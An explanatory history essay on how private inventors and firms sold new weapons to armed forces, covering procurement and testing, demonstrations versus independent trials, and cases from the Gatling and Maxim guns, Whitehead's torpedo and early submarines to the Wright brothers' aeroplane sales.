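# How private developers sell new and dangerous technologies to armed forces, from the machine gun to frontier AI

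## How armed forces come to buy a new weapon, and what a demonstration can prove

Armed forces mostly buy weapons they have asked for. A service or a defence ministry states a need, and a company or a state arsenal builds something to meet it. Since the 1860s, private inventors and companies have also built weapons with their own money and then looked for an army or navy to buy them. The Maxim gun, an early machine gun, was sold this way. The AI models that the US Defense Department contracted for in 2025, which their makers had first developed for civilian customers, also partly followed this route.

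The buyer often has no settled idea of what the new device is for, and most of what it knows about the device comes from the seller.

### The usual order, and how a private venture reverses it

On paper, a purchase begins with doctrine, a force's agreed teaching on what a weapon is for, who uses it and how it fits with other arms. The buyer draws on doctrine to write a requirement, a formal statement of what a new system must do. Development follows, then a trial, then adoption. Adoption means regular purchase and use by trained people, so a few samples in a storehouse do not count. Real programmes overlap and repeat these steps, but the order still matters because each step supplies the standard for the next. A force needs doctrine to judge whether a requirement is sensible, and a requirement to judge whether a weapon has passed its trial.

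Doctrine can also matter more than equipment. Greenwalt (2025), in *Developing a Model of National Security Innovation*, points out that France had more tanks than Germany at the start of the Second World War, but had a different concept of how to operate them, which failed.

The American system shows the usual order in its most elaborate form. A Congressional Research Service overview that predates the latest reforms describes the steps. Planners first look for gaps in what the forces can do. A council of senior officers reviews each gap and may recommend a remedy that needs no new equipment, such as a change of tactics. If equipment is needed, officials compare the options on effectiveness, cost, schedule and risk. The chosen system must then pass a decision point, called a milestone, before each of three stages: maturing the technology, full engineering development and production. Production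 starts at a low rate, partly to provide units for testing, and rises to full rate only after sufficient field testing.

A private venture, a system that a company or inventor develops before any military order, starts in the middle of this sequence, with development. The seller then shows the result, and the buyer may take some samples. A requirement comes only after that, and it may well describe the product already on offer. Doctrine comes last, if at all. The buyer may never ask whether a change of tactics would have met the need, or what else the same money could have bought. On the other hand, the developer bears the cost if the system fails before any order, and the buyer sees something it might never have thought to specify.

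Innovation researchers distinguish between demand pull, in which a buyer's need, backed by money, prompts development, and technology push, in which the invention comes first and the search for a use follows. One example of demand pull, from *Military Innovation and the Prospects for Defense-Led Energy Innovation* in Issues in Science and Technology, is the hope that large defence purchases would make low-emission technologies cheap enough to compete in commercial markets. *Is DoD wasting the creative resources of the country by dictating solutions?* (Lofgren, 2022) reproduces a case for technology push from 1975, when industry consultant David Soergel told Congress that new technology can sometimes offer solutions to problems. A buyer that specifies the solution in its requirement excludes such offers.

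Recent American policy has moved some way towards push, giving suppliers more say in the solution while the buyer still names the problem. In August 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered the end of the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), which had set requirements across the services for 22 years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*. The published text, the Office of the Secretary of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (stamped November 2025), returns responsibility for requirements to the individual services, which are to engage industry earlier and accommodate "buy-before-build" approaches. The council of senior officers keeps the narrower job of ranking the main operational problems each year.

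### What decides whether a force adopts a weapon

A successful demonstration and a signed order are not enough for a weapon to be adopted, and scholars disagree about what else is needed. *Military Innovation Studies* (Griffin 2017) reviews four schools of thought, each focused on a different factor: relations between civilians and soldiers, rivalry between services, rivalry between branches within a service, and culture.

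Barry Posen founded the civil-military school with a 1984 book on British, French and German doctrine between the world wars. He argues that armed forces resist change until civilian leaders intervene. Civilians lack the knowledge to write doctrine themselves, so they have to work through "mavericks", officers who already agree that change is necessary, as Small Wars Journal summarises the argument. Stephen Rosen's 1991 book argues that change comes from within the service. Senior officers must first redefine how the service will fight, which Rosen calls a new theory of victory, and then open paths to promotion for younger officers who take up the new way of fighting. Without those paths, years spent on a new weapon do little for an officer's career.

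These two theories imply different strategies for someone selling a weapon. If Posen is right, the seller needs to impress a minister who has a sympathetic colonel close by. If Rosen is right, a minister's enthusiasm may lead to an order for samples and little more, since no one inside the service has a career reason to learn to use the weapon. Both theories can hold at different stages, with civilians getting a weapon bought and promotion boards later determining whether the service keeps it.

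Enthusiasm among the troops does not guarantee lasting adoption either. Griffin cites Nina Kollars's research on gun trucks, which soldiers improvised. It found that informal networks handled the immediate task well but did not necessarily produce any permanent change in the force.

Michael Horowitz (2010) argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* that to adopt a military innovation, a state needs both the money to buy or build the technology and the capacity to change its recruiting, training or operations to suit it. A cheap device that requires an army to reorganise can therefore spread more slowly than an expensive one that fits into existing units. A seller can lower the price but can do much less to help the army reorganise.

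Kuo (2022) argues in *Dangerous Changes* that innovation can leave a force worse at fighting, most often when its commitments already exceed its resources. Kuo's dissertation, *Military Magic*, explains the mechanism most clearly, using cases ranging from interwar tank forces to US Army divisions in the 1950s and 1960s. Senior officers with too many commitments and too few resources gamble on a radically new capability and cut older ones to make room for it. In war, the new capability turns out to be unable to do the job alone, and combat units have to relearn the methods that the service had dropped. If Kuo is right, overstretched forces are the most open to a seller's promises and would also be hurt most by a bad purchase.

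### Three kinds of evidence

In a seller's demonstration, the developer chooses the ground, the target, the weather, the crew and the number of rehearsals. The demonstration can prove that the device did a certain thing at least once. That proof is very useful when the buyer doubts that anyone can do it at all, but much less useful when the buyer doubts that the device will work in mud, in the hands of tired conscripts or under enemy fire.

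In an independent trial, the buyer or a third party sets the conditions and the pass mark. One example is the operational test in American law, which the U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* defines as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to determine whether a weapon is effective and suitable. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, a major weapons programme may not go beyond low-rate production until it has completed such a test. The contractor's employees may not help conduct the test, except in roles they would also fill in combat. A contractor that helped develop the system may not help set the criteria for judging it. Computer modelling or a review of documents does not count as an operational test.

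Excluding the seller from a test is not enough to make it impartial, because officials who have staked their careers on a programme also want it to pass. Congress created the Pentagon's independent test office in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed its tests. It strengthened the law in 1986, after unrealistic tests of how well the Bradley armoured vehicle survived enemy fire. This history comes from *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet by POGO, a campaign group that opposes recent cuts to the office.

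The test office had 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June after Hegseth ordered cuts, and 45 by January 2026, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) by Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year. GAO found that the remaining staff took on more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Coverage is thinnest for the fastest purchases. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 efforts on one fast-track route, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

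Outsiders can now see less of the results as well. On 30 July 2026 the office's director restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports, as The Straits Times reported in *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into profiles of American weaknesses. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that hiding reports of malfunctions could lead to service members' deaths. Both concerns are real, but constituents and foreign buyers now have less evidence for checking a manufacturer's claims.

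Buyers tend to find use in war the most persuasive evidence. Greenwalt, a former Pentagon official who has campaigned for looser purchasing rules, goes further, saying that the quality of a military innovation is a subjective call until someone uses it in a conflict or the commercial market judges it. No trial range reproduces a thinking enemy. But nobody controls the conditions in a war, and a seller can choose which battles to talk about. Success in one war also need not carry over to another. Small Wars Journal's *Contemporary American Military Innovation* makes this point about systems that did very well in combat, though not in the kind they were designed for.

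### A worked example

How much a demonstration proves depends on the conditions chosen for it. Suppose a buyer thinks a device has a 20% chance of working in the field. A working device passes any demonstration 95% of the time. A faulty one passes a staged demonstration 60% of the time, because the seller has arranged favorable conditions, but passes an independent trial only 10% of the time.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 such devices work and 800 do not. In staged showings, 190 of the working devices pass, and so do 480 of the faulty ones. A device that passes therefore has about a 28% chance of working (190 out of 670). In independent trials, the same 190 working devices pass but only 80 faulty ones do, so a device that passes has about a 70% chance of working (190 out of 270).

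| Type of showing | Working devices that pass (of 200) | Faulty devices that pass (of 800) | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's demonstration | 190 | 480 | 28% | 3% |
| Independent trial | 190 | 80 | 70% | 1% |

The result depends on the ratio between the two pass rates, which is 95 to 60 (about 1.6) for the staged showing and 95 to 10 (9.5) for the independent trial. An observer who watches only the device sees a pass both times, but a bad device is much more likely to pass the staged showing.

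Five staged passes would carry about as much weight as one independent pass, but only if each showing gave a faulty device a fresh chance to fail. If the seller uses the same prepared ground every time, the fifth success adds very little to the first. Hidden attempts weaken the evidence further. If a seller tries twice in private and shows the buyer only a success, a faulty device gets through 84% of the time, and the buyer's belief that the device works should rise from 20% to just 23%.

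Independent trials can mislead too, usually by making a weapon look worse than it is. Suppose the testers have no doctrine for the device and use it badly, so that a working one passes only half the time. A failure then lowers the buyer's estimate of the chance that the device works to about 12%, whereas a failure in a well-run trial would lower it to about 1%. An inventor who complains that the army tested the weapon wrongly may be making excuses, but may also be right.

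### How commercial pressure acts

Some of what a seller does to win an order changes what the buyer believes, and some changes what the buyer stands to lose by refusing, but very little changes whether the device works.

A free sample lets an armed force try a device without first deciding whether to pay for it, and the users may then ask for more. It also hides later costs. Operation and support can account for up to 70% of a system's lifetime cost, according to the Congressional Research Service. A well-connected patron, such as a minister, a monarch or a retired general, can get a seller a hearing that an unknown inventor would wait years for, but the patron's confidence may rest on the same staged demonstration that everyone else saw. Press reports may rest on it too, and they make a refusal look timid in public.

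News that a rival has ordered the weapon is more powerful, because it can persuade a buyer who has learned nothing new about the weapon itself. For a buyer who sees a 28% chance that the weapon works, buying makes sense once going without a working weapon would be more than about two and a half times as bad as being stuck with a faulty one. A rival's order can make going without seem that bad, even if the buyer still puts the chance at 28%. Buyers may also treat the order as evidence of quality, though the rival may have seen the same demonstration and reasoned in the same way.

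Suppliers lobby over both budgets and purchasing rules. Before JCIDS ended, Greenwalt and a co-author, Dan Patt, had advised the new administration to "burn it down". Sankar (2025), of the software supplier Palantir, celebrated that they "got results". Many critics of the old process had nothing to sell, so the advice may well have been good. But suppliers have an obvious interest in who writes requirements and how early they can take part in the discussions. A company that hires former officials learns how the buyer decides and whom to contact. Such hiring can also influence serving officials, who may go easier on a company they hope to join.

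Dependence develops later, when the buyer's work relies on the product and the supplier has become hard to replace. Crews train on the system, units reorganise around it, and other equipment or software comes to rely on it. The supplier can then raise prices or resist conditions with less fear of losing the customer. At that stage, a poor trial result is more likely to lead to a repair contract than to a cancellation.

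## Machine guns, torpedoes and submarines sold to unprepared forces, 1862–1904

Richard Gatling, an inventor of farm machinery in Indianapolis, designed a hand-cranked gun in the summer of 1861, a few months after the American Civil War began. No army had asked for it, and private investors paid for the first production guns. Over the next forty years other inventors sold armed forces an automatic machine gun, a self-propelled torpedo and a submarine before anyone had settled how to use them.

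### The Gatling gun

Gatling's first model had six barrels that turned around an axis. Loaded steel chambers fell from a hopper, and as the operator cranked, the barrels fired in turn, at up to 200 rounds a minute. *The Development of the Gatling Gun* (Marcot, 1991) traces the early demonstrations through government archives. The governor of Indiana watched several and wrote to the War Department in December 1862 to recommend the gun, but got no reply. The Navy tested a gun in Washington in May and July 1863, and Admiral John Dahlgren then allowed any interested commander to order some. Gatling wrote to one of them, Admiral David Porter, offering guns at $1,000 each, and Porter ordered one.

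The Army refused to test Gatling's guns. Gatling later recalled that its chief of ordnance, James Ripley, called them "mechanical freaks" and said experiments would have to wait until the war was over, according to Civil War News' *The Gatling Gun*. Ripley may also have heard reports, never proved, that Gatling sympathised with the Confederacy.

Gatling's business partner then bypassed the ordnance department. In Baltimore he showed the gun to General Benjamin Butler, who wrote a personal cheque for $12,000 for a dozen guns with carriages and ammunition. According to *The Machine Gun* (Chinn, 1951), a history written for the US Navy, the partner did not mention Ripley's refusal. Butler's men took a couple of the guns to the siege of Petersburg, where, Marcot found, they fired them only at some unsuspecting Confederates during a lull. The purchase therefore provided almost no evidence of the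 gun's value in battle. Gatling received no money from the sale, because his partner mixed Butler's $12,000 with his own funds and lost both when his pork-packing business failed.

Ripley had some reason for caution. Gas leaked between the chamber and the barrel, and the wedge Gatling added to close the gap made the crank hard to turn. Chinn reports that the bore narrowed towards the muzzle, to allow for chambers that did not line up exactly, and that bullets often struck the target sideways. Gatling did not fix the main fault until late 1864, when he redesigned the gun so that a metal cartridge sat inside the barrel.

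The Army tested the new version in January 1865. One barrel burst after 220 rounds, and the testing officer objected to the rifling, the sight and the carriage. But no gas escaped, and the other barrels kept firing. The officer who forwarded the report wrote that the only question left was "whether such a piece would be of use in actual service". The Army did not try to answer that question. Instead, Alexander Dyer, Ripley's second successor, asked for a bigger gun with a one-inch bore that could fire buckshot, which made it more like a small cannon. Testers then compared Gatlings with howitzers firing grapeshot, and the Gatlings scored more hits. In August 1866 the Army adopted the gun and ordered 100, half of them in the one-inch size, for about $178,000.

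The Army bought the Gatling as a kind of cannon and kept treating it as one. According to David Armstrong's *Bullets and Bureaucrats*, as summarised in Forgotten Weapons' *Book Review*, the gun was heavy and went on an artillery carriage, so officers compared it with field guns, which outperformed it, and sent it to forts. The garrisons there stored it carefully but had almost no ammunition to practise with, so nobody could learn what else it might do. Some tacticians thought it should protect artillery batteries and free the infantry to fight elsewhere, according to *Rifle Caliber Artillery* (2004), and few imagined soldiers wheeling it forward alongside an attack. Captain John Parker did roughly that in Cuba in 1898, over the objections of his immediate superior. The Army then asked him to work out how machine guns should fit into infantry regiments, which it had not asked anyone to do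 before.

Foreign buyers ran their own tests. In Baden in 1869, a Gatling put 88% of its bullets into a target 800 metres away, while 100 picked riflemen firing the same number of rounds hit with 27%. In the first British trials the gun jammed constantly. The testers insisted on using their standard cartridge, a tube of rolled brass with a separate iron base, and the gun's extractor tore the base off. With better cartridges the Gatling did well, and the British concluded that it could not match certain field guns but that artillery needed it as a supporting weapon. Chinn, who describes both sets of trials, blames British stubbornness for the failures, but they also showed that the gun was unsuitable for an army still using those cartridges.

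Armies were buying Gatling guns before these arguments were settled. By June 1867 Gatling had first orders from Japan, Switzerland and Prussia. Russia later bought 400 guns in under a year, and the Ottoman Empire also bought Gatlings, so both sides had them when the two empires went to war in 1877.

### Maxim's automatic gun

Hiram Maxim, an American electrical engineer working in London, liked to say that a fellow American in Vienna had told him to forget electricity and help Europeans cut each other's throats. He began work on an automatic gun in 1883. Albert Vickers, of the steelmaking family, helped back the company that followed.

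A Gatling needs someone to turn the crank. Maxim used the gun's own recoil instead, and Chinn's chapter *Maxim Machine Guns* describes the cycle:

1. When a cartridge fires, the barrel and the bolt behind it slide back together about three-quarters of an inch.
2. A jointed arm called a toggle, which has held the bolt shut, then bends and lets the bolt travel further back alone.
3. The moving bolt pulls the empty case out of the barrel and a fresh cartridge out of the belt. It also stretches a spring.
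4. The front of the bolt drops, which brings the fresh cartridge into line with the barrel.
5. The spring drives the bolt forward again, the cartridge enters the barrel and the toggle straightens and locks.
6. If the gunner is still pressing the trigger, the cartridge fires and the cycle repeats.

This also removed a common cause of jams, because nothing in Maxim's gun moved until the cartridge had fired. Frightened gunners tended to turn the crank of an older gun too fast, and if a damp cartridge was slow to go off, it could explode after the crank had opened the breech.

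Maxim showed the gun in his Hatton Garden workshop to dukes, generals and the Prince of Wales, and visitors fired more than 200,000 cartridges. In Maxim's own account, printed in Mottelay's *The Life and Work of Sir Hiram Maxim* (1920), an early version fired perfectly for thousands of these visitors but would not work at all when he took it out in heavy rain. A squirt of water was enough to stop it. Indoor demonstrations could not have revealed this fault, and Maxim redesigned the action after finding it.

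The British government set its own requirements for the Maxim gun, which had to weigh less than 100 pounds and fire 400 rounds in one minute, 600 in two and 1,000 in four. Three guns passed in March 1887, and the government bought them. It then tested the Maxim against its rivals at Hythe for a whole winter.

Austria ran one of the most informative trials of the Maxim gun in July 1888. The gun hit with all 30 shots at 200 metres and with 45 of 60 at 1,575 metres. The testers then fired 13,504 rounds to see what would break. The mainspring broke after 7,281 rounds, the striker after 10,223 and a buffer after 11,418, though each took only seconds to replace. Water alone did no harm, but water and dust together badly affected the mechanism, especially the feed. The committee asked for a stronger buffer spring and spare parts, and judged the Maxim the best machine gun it had tried. Invention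 & Technology's *The Man Behind The Killing Machine* reports that at a showing near Vienna the year before, Maxim had shot the emperor's initials into a target about a hundred yards away. The display delighted the emperor but did not test how long the springs would last or how dust would affect the gun.

In Germany, trials of the Maxim gun used thousands of rounds but led to no order. Then the Prince of Wales mentioned the gun to the Kaiser, and the two went to see it at Spandau, near Berlin. Teams of four needed about a minute to fire 333 rounds from each hand-worked gun. Maxim, working alone, fired the same number from his gun in less than half a minute, and the Kaiser said, "That is the gun—There is no other." This story comes from Maxim. The German army formed its first permanent machine-gun detachments only in 1901, although Maxim said that every branch of the German forces adopted the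 gun at once.

The firing rates below also come from Maxim, who published them in the journal *Engineering* in 1892. They varied mainly with the cartridge.

| Buyer | Rounds per minute | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 666 | Bought three trial guns in 1887 and ordered 120 more in October 1888 |
| Switzerland | 612 | Bought 72 between 1891 and 1894 |
| Italy | 620 | Made no early purchase, as it already owned many hand-cranked Gardner guns |
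| Austria-Hungary | 620–770 | Trial committee reported strongly in favour |
| Germany | 600–700 | Used some in East Africa from 1888; army detachments from 1901 |
| Russia | about 440 | Navy ordered 12 after the 1887 showing, then received 179 in 1897 |
| United States | 775 | Army adopted the gun in 1904 |

The fastest rate came from the United States, the last of these countries to adopt the gun, so a lack of speed clearly did not hold buyers back. Some thought the gun fired too fast. French and German committees independently concluded that 250 rounds a minute would be best, and Maxim built guns with regulators for them, but the regulator was as complicated as the rest of the mechanism. *Hiram Maxim*, Leader's 1915 review of the inventor's memoir, relates that the King of Denmark, when shown Maxim's larger shell-firing gun, calculated that it would bankrupt his kingdom in about two hours.

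### Colonial wars and the wait in Europe

The Maxim's first heavy use in war was in Africa. In 1893, forces of the British South Africa Company used it against the Ndebele (then called the Matabele) in what is now Zimbabwe. Chinn reports that 50 men with four Maxims killed 3,000 of 5,000 attackers. Other accounts of the main battle, on the Shangani river, give the company about 700 men and five Maxims. In 1898 an Anglo-Egyptian army used Maxims at Omdurman in Sudan. Chinn puts the Sudanese dead at 20,000 and credits the Maxims with three-quarters of them, but most estimates are nearer 12,000, and artillery and rifles also did much of the killing. These figures are uncertain, but the guns were clearly very effective against massed charges over open ground by people without modern artillery.

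European officers could reasonably doubt that this was good evidence about a war in Europe, where an enemy would shell any machine gun it could see. Smoke made the gun easy to see until smokeless powder spread in the 1890s. Garnet Wolseley, the British general who did most to bring the Maxim into service, was struck by how much smoke it made at an early demonstration.

British artillery experts rejected the larger shell-firing gun, nicknamed the pom-pom, overlooking a use that the Boers later found. The experts considered it too large to use against people and too small to use against fortifications, and thought a field battery would quickly knock it out. The Boers bought some, hid them behind rocks and brush, and used smokeless ammunition. In the South African War that began in 1899, they put whole British batteries out of action before the gunners could tell where the shells were coming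 from. Britain then bought pom-poms too.

European armies first saw two modern armies use rifle-calibre machine guns against each other on a large scale in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. They bought many more afterwards, but were still arguing over who should control the guns when the First World War began.

### Stubborn officers or faulty guns?

John Ellis's *The Social History of the Machine Gun* (1975) blames armies' slow adoption of the gun largely on their officers. Many came from the landed classes, believed that courage and the cavalry charge decided battles, and saw the machine gun as a weapon for colonial wars. The other explanation is that the early guns were bad. The British officer Charles Callwell, in his manual *Small Wars*, lists four battles between 1879 and 1887 in which machine guns jammed, some with unfortunate results.

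If defects were the main obstacle, armies should have acted quickly once an inventor fixed them, and in one sense the US Army did. It tested the leak-free Gatling in January 1865 and ordered 100 guns within twenty months. Even Dahlgren's Navy bought very few of the faulty first model after allowing purchases in 1863, so Ripley's refusal probably hurt the North less than Gatling's admirers think.

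The US Army still had no infantry role for the Gatling in 1898, and defects cannot explain the long delay. In October 1873 the Navy had fired 100,000 rounds from one gun in three days without any serious breakdown. Conservatism explains part of the delay, but Armstrong's account also points to small peacetime budgets and a lack of interest in finding the gun's best use. Even an open-minded officer would have learned little about the gun without ammunition to practise with.

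Even armies that were eager to buy could choose badly. After 1904 the US Army replaced its Maxims with a lighter gun, the Benét-Mercié, which had proved easier to carry and quicker into action in a brief trial. The Army found only later that the new gun was much less accurate at range and fired more slowly. Armies were slow to buy the first machine guns mostly because the guns had defects, and they used later ones poorly because they lacked doctrine and practice.

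### Whitehead's torpedo

Navies took up the torpedo much faster. Robert Whitehead was an English engineer who ran a factory in Fiume, Austria-Hungary (now Rijeka, Croatia). In 1864 a retired Austrian naval officer, Giovanni Luppis, brought him an idea for an explosive boat steered from the shore by ropes. Whitehead abandoned that design and by 1866 had built an underwater weapon propelled by compressed air. It did not hold a constant depth until 1868, when he added a device that sailors called "the Secret". A valve sensed the water pressure, a pendulum sensed the tilt, and together they moved the fins.

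Austria-Hungary wanted Whitehead's torpedo but could not afford exclusive rights, so it bought a licence that left him free to sell to others. In 1870 British officers tested the torpedo in the Medway, where it sank an old anchored ship. The following year Britain paid £15,000 for the secret of the torpedo and a non-exclusive right to make it. France, Germany, Italy, Russia and several smaller navies followed during the 1870s.

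A non-exclusive licence for Whitehead's torpedo gave the buyer the drawings, the secret and permission to manufacture, but it did not stop a rival from buying the same things. A navy that wanted exclusive rights would have had to pay Whitehead for every later sale he gave up, so the price would have risen with the number of navies. Each navy therefore paid a fairly modest sum for a lead that it knew would be short. Refusing would have been worse, since the rival could buy anyway. Every sale also gave the remaining navies another reason to buy, because one more possible enemy now had torpedoes. Whitehead could earn more from this arrangement than from any single government, without misleading anyone about the weapon.

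The torpedo was still crude in 1877, when a British warship fired one at the Peruvian ironclad *Huáscar* and missed. The following January, Russian boats sank an Ottoman steamer with torpedoes at Batum. This privately developed weapon led navies to build small, fast torpedo boats, and they then needed light quick-firing guns to stop them. Britain issued a formal request for such guns, and Maxim, in the account that Mottelay prints, recalled competing with Armstrong, Hotchkiss and Nordenfelt to supply them.

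The US Navy declined Whitehead's offers and tried for two decades to develop its own torpedo. In 1891 it ordered Whitehead torpedoes from E.W. Bliss, an American firm that held a licence. Katherine Epstein's *Torpedo* (2014) argues that the weapon changed how governments dealt with inventors. Developing it required so many expensive experiments that neither the state nor a company could easily do it alone, and once both had contributed money and ideas, they fought over who owned the improvements.

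### Nordenfelt's steam submarines and Holland's boat

Thorsten Nordenfelt, a Swedish gun manufacturer with a business in Britain, paid for a submarine designed by an English clergyman, George Garrett. In September 1885 he demonstrated it off the Swedish coast to officers from many countries. The large navies were unimpressed. Greece bought the boat in 1886 for about £9,000, and the Ottoman Empire, Greece's rival, ordered two larger ones the same year.

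A coal-fired boiler drove the boats on the surface. Before diving, the crew had to put out the fire and seal the funnel. The boat then ran on steam from water heated in advance. The hull stayed slightly buoyant, and propellers on vertical shafts pulled it down. This only worked if the boat stayed level, which it almost never did. As soon as the bow dipped, water in the boiler and the half-full tanks ran forward and pushed it down further. When the crew of an Ottoman boat fired a torpedo, the bow rose because it had lost the torpedo's weight, and the boat slid backwards. According to some accounts, it sank.

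The buyers got almost nothing for their money. Greece never used its boat in service and eventually scrapped it. The Ottoman navy had trouble finding men willing to serve in its two boats and left them to rust in the dockyard. Nordenfelt built a fourth boat and meant to sell it to Russia, but it ran aground off Denmark on the way in 1888, and the Russians refused to pay. A day of surface running and short dives before foreign officers had shown that the first boat could submerge, but not that an ordinary crew could steer one at a set depth and fire a torpedo from it.

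John Holland, an Irish-born schoolteacher in New Jersey, had been building submarines since the 1870s, at first with money from Irish revolutionaries. In 1895 his company won a US Navy contract for a boat called the *Plunger*. The Navy required a high surface speed, which meant using steam power. The steam engine made the boat unbearably hot inside, and the Navy never accepted it.

While that contract was going wrong, the company built another boat, the *Holland VI*, with its own money and to Holland's own ideas. It had a petrol engine for the surface and an electric motor for underwater, so it had no boiler to cool or flood. Its ballast tanks were full when it dived, so the water in them could not move about and shift the boat's weight. Holland used fins to steer it down at an angle rather than sinking it level.

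The submarine launched in 1897, but Navy trials in 1898 showed that it steered badly, so the company rebuilt the stern. In November 1899 it passed a Navy board's test, which required it to run a mile underwater, surface, fire a torpedo and return. The Navy bought it in April 1900 for $150,000, less than the company had spent building it, and ordered more. Britain then had Vickers build five under licence. During the Russo-Japanese War the company sold submarines to both sides.

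Nordenfelt and Holland both built submarines before they had a buyer. Holland's was better designed, but unlike Nordenfelt's, it also had a customer that tested it, rejected it, and tested it again after changes. The buyer doesn't deserve all the credit, though, because the Navy's requirement for the *Plunger* had more or less ruled out a good submarine.

### Zaharoff and the sabotage stories

Basil Zaharoff, born in the Ottoman town of Muğla in 1849, was Nordenfelt's salesman in the Balkans. He joined Nordenfelt as an agent in 1877, at £5 a week according to Time's *Books*, and worked for Vickers from 1897 to 1927, becoming one of the richest men in the world. These facts are well established, but there is much weaker evidence for writers' claims that he wrecked Maxim's trials and invented the modern arms race.

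In the best-known story, Zaharoff got Maxim's gunner too drunk to demonstrate the gun at a trial in La Spezia, Italy, and later tampered with its breech or swapped its ammunition for bad cartridges. Invention & Technology tells all this as fact, and American Heritage's *Hiram Maxim* describes a ruthless Zaharoff shadowing Maxim as Maxim tried to sell to the European powers. But in Chinn's account of La Spezia, Maxim's gun beat the Nordenfelt and then fired perfectly after three days in the sea.

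A mechanical fault could also explain the trouble in Vienna without sabotage. Austrian law prevented Maxim from taking service cartridges out of the country, so he had some made in Birmingham from a drawing. The manufacturer misread the continental measurements and put in too little powder. Maxim found that the gun would fire these weak cartridges if he lightened the springs. In the official trial the mainspring was too weak and broke. Nobody has shown that the lightened springs caused the failure, but springs adjusted for weak cartridges could well give way under full-strength ones.

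The 1888 merger of the two companies also has two versions. In the legend, Maxim gave in because Zaharoff had outsold him. Maxim said Nordenfelt came to him because he saw that hand-cranked guns were obsolete. Maxim was hardly a neutral witness, but the terms fit his account fairly well, since his small workshop joined Nordenfelt's much larger business as an equal.

The submarine story is closer to the truth. Greece bought one boat, and the Ottomans then bought two. Zaharoff may well have used the Greek sale to frighten the Ottomans, but no record of what he told them seems to survive. In Invention & Technology the Greeks then buy two more, and in other versions the Russians do, but neither sale happened.

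This does not make Zaharoff honest, since bribery rarely leaves records. Later claims that arms firms planted newspaper reports about machine guns are better documented. But Smithsonian Magazine's *The Mysterious Mr. Zedzed* notes that Zaharoff spread many of the rumours about himself. He lived on commission, so a reputation for being able to fix any sale was useful to him. Robert Neumann, an early biographer, looked for Zaharoff's file in the archives of the Vienna War Office and found an empty folder.

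## Inventors who wanted terms before disclosure: the aeroplane, naval fire control and the death ray, 1905–1926

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, the economist Kenneth Arrow (1962) described a problem with selling secrets, now called the disclosure paradox. Buyers cannot tell what information is worth to them until they have it, and by then they have no need to pay. The problem disappears if the seller can legally control how others use the information, but Arrow thought the law could never give full control, because using an idea reveals at least part of it. Buyers who cannot inspect a secret must judge it in other ways, for example by what similar secrets have turned out to be worth. Most of the wonder weapons that strangers offered to war ministries were worthless, so an unknown inventor with a real one started at a disadvantage.

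Wilbur and Orville Wright, bicycle makers from Dayton, Ohio, wanted a signed contract before they flew for any buyer. They controlled their aeroplane partly by twisting its wings, and an engineer with a good view of a flight, or a camera, might have worked out how. Demonstrating Whitehead's torpedo carried less of this risk, because navies could watch it sink a ship without seeing the valve and pendulum that controlled its depth.

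### The Wright brothers' deadlock

The Wrights paid for their own experiments. In January 1905, just over a year after their first powered flight, they wrote to their congressman, Robert Nevin. In the letter, which Air & Space Forces Magazine reprinted in *The First Airplane Offer* (2002), they reported 105 flights in 1904, the best two about three miles long. They suggested using the machine in war for scouting and carrying messages. They offered the government either finished machines at a contract price or all their data with a licence to use their patents.

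Nevin's staff forwarded the letter to the Army's Board of Ordnance and Fortification. The Board replied that it could not pay for experiments, which the Wrights had not asked it to do, and that their machine did not seem to have reached "the stage of practical operation". The War Department had already spent $50,000 on an aeroplane by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution. The aeroplane crashed in 1903, and Congress was looking into the matter, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The First Military Airplane* (2004). The Board seems to have judged the Wrights by Langley's record. In a June 1905 letter to Octave Chanute, an engineer and friend, Wilbur Wright called the reply a "flat turndown".

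By then the brothers had also written to Britain. They proposed a contract under which the War Office would pay nothing until trial flights had shown its representatives that the machine met the agreed specification. Both sides accepted that a flight should come before payment. They disagreed only about whether one should also come before the contract, as the War Office wanted.

France came closer to buying. In December 1905 Arnold Fordyce, acting for investors who meant to give an aeroplane to the French government, signed a contract to buy one from the Wrights for $200,000. According to the National Park Service's *What Dreams We Have*, the investors put $5,000 into escrow and had until 5 April 1906 to deposit the rest. The Wrights would then go to France and fly. If the machine did not perform as promised, the buyer could dissolve the contract and owe nothing.

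The French then asked for a machine that could carry two men to a height of 300 metres. In January 1906 Orville Wright wrote to Arnold Fordyce, quoting two prices for it. For two million francs (about $400,000), the brothers would agree not to supply any other government until three months after they had fulfilled the contract. Without that restriction, the price was 1.2 million francs. Wright justified the high figures partly by the risk: "In case we fail in any particular, we do not receive one franc."

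A French commission came to Dayton that March and asked to see a flight. The Wrights refused, but showed the visitors photographs and introduced them to people who had watched the machine fly. This persuaded the commission to recommend the purchase. But the French government had wanted the aeroplane because of a dispute with Germany over Morocco, and that crisis had passed. The government asked for another year's exclusive option and a guaranteed altitude of 600 feet, and the Wrights ended the talks. In the summer they offered Britain one machine with instruction for $100,000, and the data needed to build more for another $100,000. The British attaché admired the brothers but found the price exorbitant, and Britain spent the money on its own research.

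The disclosure paradox explains only part of this. The French commission and the British attaché both believed the Wrights without seeing a flight, and the sales still failed. The release clause protected a buyer from paying for a machine that did not fly, but it did not lower the price of a working one. Wilbur later called the belief that others would soon catch up a serious obstacle. Chanute suspected in late 1907 that European officials were stalling until competition drove the price down. A government that expects to pay much less in two years has a reason to wait, even if it is sure the machine works.

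### Specification 486

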